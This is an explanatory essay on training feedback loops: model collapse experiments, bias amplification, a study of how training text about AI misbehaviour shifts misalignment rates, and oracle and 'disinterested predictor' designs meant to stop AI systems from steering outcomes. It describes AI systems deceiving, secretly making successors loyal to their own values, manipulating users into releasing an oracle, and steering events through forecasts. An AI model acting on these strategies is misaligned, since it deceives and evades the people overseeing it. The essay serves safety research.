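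Correction is much slower if developers keep all their old data. Suppose the 30% figure comes from a first training set of 10 billion words, and each round adds 1 billion human words and 9 billion from the latest model. Each round's human text is then a smaller share of the total, so it corrects less of the error. Hardt shows that the error is roughly proportional to t⁻ʳ, where t is the number of rounds and r is the human share of each addition, here 0.1. After ten rounds, 81% of the error remains. Halving it takes about 1,500 rounds, compared with seven if each training set contains only new text.

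### Why rare items disappear

If λ = 1, there is no human text to correct the model. Hardt's formula then gives P(t+1) = P(t), so each model is a perfect copy of the last. Real training sets are finite, however, and can miss rare items.

Suppose one story in a collection of 100 is about a lighthouse. A model that learns the collection perfectly writes a lighthouse story 1% of the time. If it writes 100 stories to train the next model, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none is about a lighthouse. In that case, neither the next model nor its successors ever write one. Lighthouse stories may also become more common by luck, so their average share stays at 1%, but after ten rounds the chance that they have disappeared is over 80%.

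*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this process always ends with only one kind of item. The chance that a particular kind remains equals its original share. The paper uses the term "model collapse" for the loss of rare items and the later loss of most variety.

A little human text prevents the loss from being permanent. If people write ten of the 100 stories in each round, a lighthouse story returns about once every ten rounds.

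### The collapse experiments of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated 64 tokens to follow each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When they included a random 10% of the original data each time, perplexity rose only slightly. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

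Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discarded the old data in each round, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table shows their results for the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, converted to perplexity.

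| Training data after the first round | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's stories only | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Latest model's stories only, in growing amounts | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Original stories and all later ones | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Perplexity with replacement had reached 18 by the tenth round. The middle row shows that extra data alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation.

The researchers also proved that, in linear regression, the error after n rounds is n times the first-round error if each round's data replace the previous round's. If the data accumulate instead, the nth dataset makes up 1/n of the total, so its random noise adds only 1/n² of the first-round error. However many rounds follow, the total error stays below 1.65 times the first-round error, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds that number.

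This is consistent with Hardt's finding that keeping old data slows correction. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data, which is worth keeping, while Hardt studies how quickly an error in the starting data fades.

Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse prevented if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. The regression example does much worse by that standard. After ten rounds of accumulation, its error is 1.55 times the first-round error, while training on ten real datasets would have cut the error to a tenth of its first-round value.

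The experiments also had limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the "original" stories. In a test with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became rare. Later theoretical results are mixed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

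### When the model exaggerates its data

Hardt's formula assumes that people publish text sampled from the model's own probabilities. Many systems choose the most likely output instead, which introduces a new error in every round. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a model that cannot distinguish nurses from doctors in photographs of female health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses. Its best guess for every photograph is "nurse". If users let it tag as many new photographs as there were originally, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would make more mistakes but leave the share unchanged.

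Suppose each model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, and a share λ of new data comes from models. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total exaggeration is at most δ/(1 − λ), provided that δ does not grow with the dataset. If λ = 0.8, the total is at most 5δ, five times the limit for a single model.

They tested this on photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new images, the figure rose to 97%. When people labelled half of the new images, it still reached 95%. The bound was too loose to be useful here, because five times the initial exaggeration of 20 percentage points is 100 points.

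For text, the method of choosing words made a large difference. One language model used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With a method close to random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so that choice, rather than finite samples, may explain some of the decline they found.

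### Experiments with larger models and mixed data

Most developers now mix generated text with large amounts of human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out which mixtures work. The generated text came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which either rewrote web pages or wrote new textbook chapters on topics from the web.

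With large amounts of data, models trained on one third model-rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage. Model-written textbook chapters did clearly worse than web text, both alone and when they made up two thirds of a mixture. A likely reason for the difference is that rewritten pages keep much of what a person wrote, while the textbook chapters come entirely from the model.

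This experiment covered a single round, so it cannot show whether small losses add up over many generations. Experiments with repeated rounds support the value of human data, but they used smaller or different models. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) tested chains of language models with only 124 million parameters and left open whether the same patterns hold in larger models.

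### Text that predicts how AI will behave

Descriptions of AI in the training text can also influence a model's behaviour. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from them to expect an AI assistant to act this way, it may do so itself when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant. These portrayals would then be partly self-fulfilling predictions.

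*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary web text plus about 1% generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

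The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, which went against what its developers wanted. The generated documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

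| Training text about AI | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, limited to the situations they covered. Removing discussion of AI helped, with a drop from 45% to 31%, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as alarming stories, so this result does not isolate the effect of negative predictions.

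All four models then received the same further training to make them useful and safe assistants. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents about good behaviour. But the model given extra documents about bad behaviour throughout its initial training ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. They also report that adding such documents only late in the initial training can leave a model more misaligned, even after later training.

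Developers may not need to start from scratch to get most of the benefit. Adding documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of the initial training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after the later training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Both figures are without the extra instruction. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

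These results do not establish how a current chatbot would behave. The models chose between two written answers, which is much easier than acting well over a long task, and they were too small for realistic tests on long tasks. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, and their later training left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. Training on documents about good behaviour also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general.

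The study also covers only one pass through the loop. In a full loop, people would write about how the trained models behave, and later models would learn from those accounts. Good and bad reputations might then both sustain themselves, as forecasts of calm or of a bank run can. The evidence that a bad reputation would last is mixed so far. The harm from documents about bad behaviour outlasted later training when the researchers added the documents late, but not when they added them throughout.

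## Training designs that remove the reward for influence

Training can reward a model for influencing people only if the model's score depends on outcomes that its predictions changed. Stop-gradients and zero-sum scores weaken this dependence by changing how training uses the score. Developers can also control which outcomes the model learns from.

### Withholding some predictions at random

Suppose a hospital phones discharged patients who have a high predicted risk of readmission. In one group of patients, 40% would return without a call and 25% would return with one. A model refitted to everyone's records would predict a 25% risk for this group, and staff might stop calling people who needed a call. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes refitting the model to a "holdout set" instead, a part of the population whose care the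 score does not guide.

If the hospital picks these patients at random, they are like the others except that staff do not see their scores. About 40% of them return, so the refitted model predicts 40% and the calls continue. Changing what happens to the patients who get calls cannot improve the model's score, because their outcomes are not used in the fit. Comparing the two groups also shows that the calls prevent about 15 readmissions per 100 patients. The estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 holdout patients and 3 points with 1,000.

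A larger holdout makes the score more accurate but leaves more people without its help. Suppose that each patient in the holdout loses one unit of health on average, and that each of the other patients loses 2/√n units because of errors in a score fitted to n holdout patients. For a population of a million, the losses are as follows.

| Holdout size | Cost to the holdout | Cost of errors to everyone else | Total |
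|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63,200 | 64,200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 29,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,700 | 105,700 |

For a population of one million, the best size is about 10,000, or 1%. For a population of 1,000, it would be about 100, or 10%, so the burden is proportionally heavier in small hospitals and for rare diseases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost of their method can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, and argue that in general no other method does better.

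They demonstrate the method on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. This example also shows the ethical problem. A woman in the holdout might develop pre-eclampsia even though a score would have led to earlier treatment, and most of the benefit from her data would go to later patients. The researchers call a holdout a safe way to update a score. That is true of the updated score, but the holdout patients may be less safe than if they had been scored.

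The objection is strongest when trials have already shown that using the score helps. If nobody knows whether it helps, as with Wisconsin's dropout warnings, a holdout is much like an ordinary trial. A hospital could exempt the patients at highest risk from the holdout, but it would then learn nothing about the people for whom errors matter most. It could instead include fewer of them and give each of their records more weight, as in the correction for police patrols.

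A holdout can also fail to remove the score's influence. Doctors who have seen hundreds of scores may change how they treat similar patients, even when they cannot see a score. The method also works only when predictions affect people one at a time. If a forecaster hid an election forecast from a tenth of the voters, there would still be only one election result to observe.

### An oracle that earns points only for unread answers

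If forecasts are normally public, some events have to go without any forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a reward scheme around such events. As a worst case, they assume that their oracle, a question-answering AI, is extremely intelligent and maximises its reward, and that some possible answer would lead its users to release it.

After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automated process waits for the outcome, scores the answer and pays the oracle. The reward is

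I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the actual outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore earns the most by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets its zero before they see it.

In the earlier bank example, a public forecast p changes the bank's chance of failing to 0.4 + 0.4p, and an ordinary forecaster scored best by announcing certain failure. This design is called the counterfactual oracle. If the bank's chance of failing is 40% when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle's expected penalty during an erasure is 0.60 for announcing certain failure and 0.24 for an honest 40%.

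Some answers must actually be erased, because otherwise every answer would earn zero and accuracy would go unrewarded. If the oracle already chooses answers to maximise its expected score, even a small chance of erasure is enough. A 1% chance divides every expected score by a hundred, which does not change which answer scores best. But an oracle that is still learning gets feedback only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased and training needs 1,000 scored answers, people have to ask about 100,000 questions. They must also do without the erased answers, some of which may be important.

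### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

The oracle forecasts a 40% chance that the bank will fail, which would be correct if nobody read the forecast. When people read it, the chance rises to 56%, so the forecast is 16 points too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Unread forecasts did not change profits. After a public forecast, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so one that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. A public forecast for that company would have to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on public ones. By this formula, a fully trained network's public forecasts would typically be off by about 4.4, with original profits ranging from 0 to 25.

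A forecast of this kind suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A city deciding whether to issue a flood warning needs to know how many people would die without one. Drivers who ask how long a route will take, however, need a forecast that accounts for other drivers reading it.

The design also limits which questions people can ask. A machine has to be able to check the answer, and the events needed to check it have to happen even when nobody reads it. If doctors don't try a medical treatment after the oracle's answer is erased, the oracle has no incentive to predict honestly whether the treatment will work.

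People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle would earn the most reward by predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect users to break this rule, since they will want to know the answer and can rephrase the question. They add that answers to related questions can reveal much of what an erased answer contained.

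Several companies with separate oracles could recreate the problem even if they all follow the rules. Suppose two companies forecast the bank's failure, and depositors read one forecast whenever the other is erased. Each oracle then does best by reporting 40% plus 0.4 times the other's forecast. The two reports agree at 66.7%, which is also the fixed point for a single public forecast. If there are several fixed points, as in a bank run, the oracles could settle on a bad one. The companies could avoid this by erasing both forecasts on the same occasions, but they would have to coordinate.

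Another variant moves the erasures into the oracle's model of the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle's reward as depending only on an imagined world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle cannot raise its reward by changing the real world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures likewise happen only in the world that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but nobody can observe the imagined outcome. Rubi and Johannes warn that training might favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

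*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach for a system called Scientist AI. The system would make predictions for a simulated world in which it does not exist or has no effect. A separate check would withhold answers that could, for example, influence an election.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the Scientist AI that forecasts the effects of its own predictions but is never rewarded for those effects.

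Training uses a fixed dataset that labels every record as either a direct observation or a statement someone made. For instance, a web page claiming the Earth is flat becomes a record that its publisher made this claim on a certain date. The predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true and explain why someone made it. The researchers hope this will stop the model from imitating the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote the text.

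The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining the data with a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing any data). The loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior exactly, which no real system could do for so many statements.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, because a wrong forecast raises its loss.

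The researchers make this precise by swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equivalent. In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The published chance of a rise becomes the true chance if it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore drive the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise below 10 and a 25% chance above it. But swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a rise from 5 the same chance as a fall from −5. The steering predictor fails this requirement because it gives the rise a 75% chance and the fall a 25% chance.

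Despite this symmetry, a predictor could steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour. They require this property of the training process, not of every intermediate predictor, since an imperfect predictor will make lopsided errors.

### Choosing what to publish

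The predictor treats its own published forecasts as interventions. Publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail may change the bank's future, but it is not evidence that the bank was already weak, just as the model's own choice of box was not evidence of where the prize was.

In the bank example, the predictor can therefore estimate how likely the bank is to fail if we publish any given forecast q. The answer is 0.4 + 0.4q. A separate program, called the scaffold, looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication and finds 66.7%. If there are several such forecasts, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to being correct.

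A guardrail then compares the chance of a specified harm if the system publishes the forecast with the chance if it publishes nothing. Suppose the harm is the bank's failure, and the guardrail withholds any forecast that would at least double the odds of it. The odds of failure are 2 to 3 if the system publishes nothing, and publishing a forecast of 66.7% raises them to 2 to 1, three times as high. The system therefore withholds the forecast, although it is honest and would be accurate once published.

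Rubi and Johannes argue that if an oracle is trained on historical data in which its own answers never affected events, the data do not determine how it will behave once its answers have an effect. One model might ignore its influence and another might exploit it, even though both fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues try to address this by training the predictor on questions about interventions and by adding simple cases in which a prediction affects its outcome. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model would generalise from simple cases to a bank run.

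### The safety argument

Even a training process that never rewards influence might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, even behind the guardrail. They argue that serious harm usually requires many wrong judgments that fit together. For a chatbot to gradually damage its users' mental health, for example, the guardrail would have to approve harmful replies repeatedly.

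They then group all possible predictors into bands with about the same loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average across all bands is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

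It is hard to show that C and R are small. To illustrate how small R could be, the researchers imagine 100 users who each have 100 critical exchanges with the chatbot. If 1% of predictors made each dangerous error and the errors were independent, the chance of a predictor making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration, but it makes the risk look far smaller than it may be, because one false belief could cause all the errors. If 1% of predictors believed that a certain kind of harmful advice was safe, they might approve it for every user, and R could then be as high as 1%. The researchers concede in an appendix that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors follow patterns that are common among predictors with the same loss.

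The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. The lack of a signal removes one way training could favour them, but an accidental correlation could still make them more common. The researchers say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

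For the system to be safe, the exact posterior must also be safe to use behind the guardrail, and the theorem does not establish that it is. For example, the data might contain too little information to reveal a danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper supports that statement, but it is unknown whether a real system could meet the conditions. The paper reports no experiments, gives only a list of requirements for marking records, and leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

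### How the loop can reopen

Bengio and colleagues allow the events that follow a prediction to enter the training data, but only as ordinary observations in a later training run. Training does not reward the current predictor for influencing those events, which answers the concern that it would learn to do so deliberately. The observations can still mislead the next predictor. It can learn how depositors respond to forecasts if the records show which forecast was public before each bank failed. Without that information, it may mistake the effect of the forecast for weakness in the banks, as in ordinary retraining. Dated records of public forecasts would help, but advice that a chatbot gives in private may not be recorded in the data.

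Developers also choose which systems to keep. Under consequence-invariant training, they may not select a predictor by its error after deployment. But a company may still abandon a design whose forecasts often failed, and customers may prefer a rival whose forecasts came true. This kind of selection is the outer loop that taught simple learners to manipulate their environment in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. No mathematical property of a single training run can prevent it, so companies would need rules for comparing whole systems. They could compare them on sealed forecasts that nobody acted on.

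Old data can contain the effects of earlier forecasts too. Suppose that every bank in the records had a public forecast of 66.7%, and 66.7% of them failed. One explanation is that forecasts have no effect and 66.7% would have failed anyway. Another is that depositors reacted to the forecasts, and only 40% would have failed without them. The records fit both explanations equally well, so a predictor that began by giving them equal weight would put the chance of failure without a forecast at 53.3%, halfway between 40% and 66.7%.

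If the second explanation is true, the guardrail releases a forecast it should block. It calculates that publishing 66.7% would multiply the odds of failure by 1.75, which is below its limit of 2, but publishing in fact triples them. This happens even though the predictor is honest. Bengio and colleagues recommend cautious limits when the predictor is uncertain, and a limit of 1.5 would have blocked this forecast. But designers would have to choose the limit without knowing how wrong the predictor might be.

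### Who chooses, and for whom

Auditing can reveal how a system chooses among fixed points, but the choice still influences events. If forecasts of calm and of a bank run would both come true, most people would want the system to publish the forecast of calm. In an election with a strong bandwagon effect, two forecasts might each make a different candidate win, and a rule to minimise harm would require judging which candidate is more harmful. Rubi and Johannes observe that choosing the prediction that is better for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, which oracles were meant to avoid.

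Staying silent is not always safer. If a forecaster withholds a storm warning, people could die. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

The researchers also exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. Someone who wanted to ruin the bank could learn from an honest predictor that publishing a forecast of 100% would raise the bank's chance of failing to 80%. A guardrail could block the answer, but only if its designers had specified this harm and the person could not remove the guardrail. The guarantee covers only one predictor, and the researchers leave interactions between several predictors to future work.

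The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the wider proposal would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a different theorem by Bengio and collaborators, and asks whether developers can enforce its main condition without assuming that the system is safe. The same question applies to C, since a developer who could show that training does not favour dangerous predictors would already have much of the safety case.

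The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics also think the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because other systems are advancing quickly. According to Wiblin, Bengio believes the predictor can also become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

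### What each design fixes

| Design | What the model learns from | Failure it addresses | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | Outcomes of people whose scores nobody used | Using a model distorts the data for the next one | Possible harm to the holdout; public forecasts |
| Counterfactual oracle | Outcomes after unread answers | A forecaster gains by steering events | Forecasts can be wrong once people read them; oracles can influence one another |
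| Disinterested predictor | A fixed set of marked records | Training rewards or selects for influence | Mistaken beliefs about causes; the choice among fixed points; misuse |

Combining designs could fix some of the remaining problems. In the example with two explanations for the bank failures, regulators could leave 20 randomly chosen banks without a forecast. If eight of them failed, the evidence would favour the second explanation by about 19 to 1. The disinterested predictor would then estimate a 41% chance of failure without a forecast, and calculate that publishing a forecast of 66.7% would almost triple the odds of failure. The guardrail would therefore withhold the forecast.
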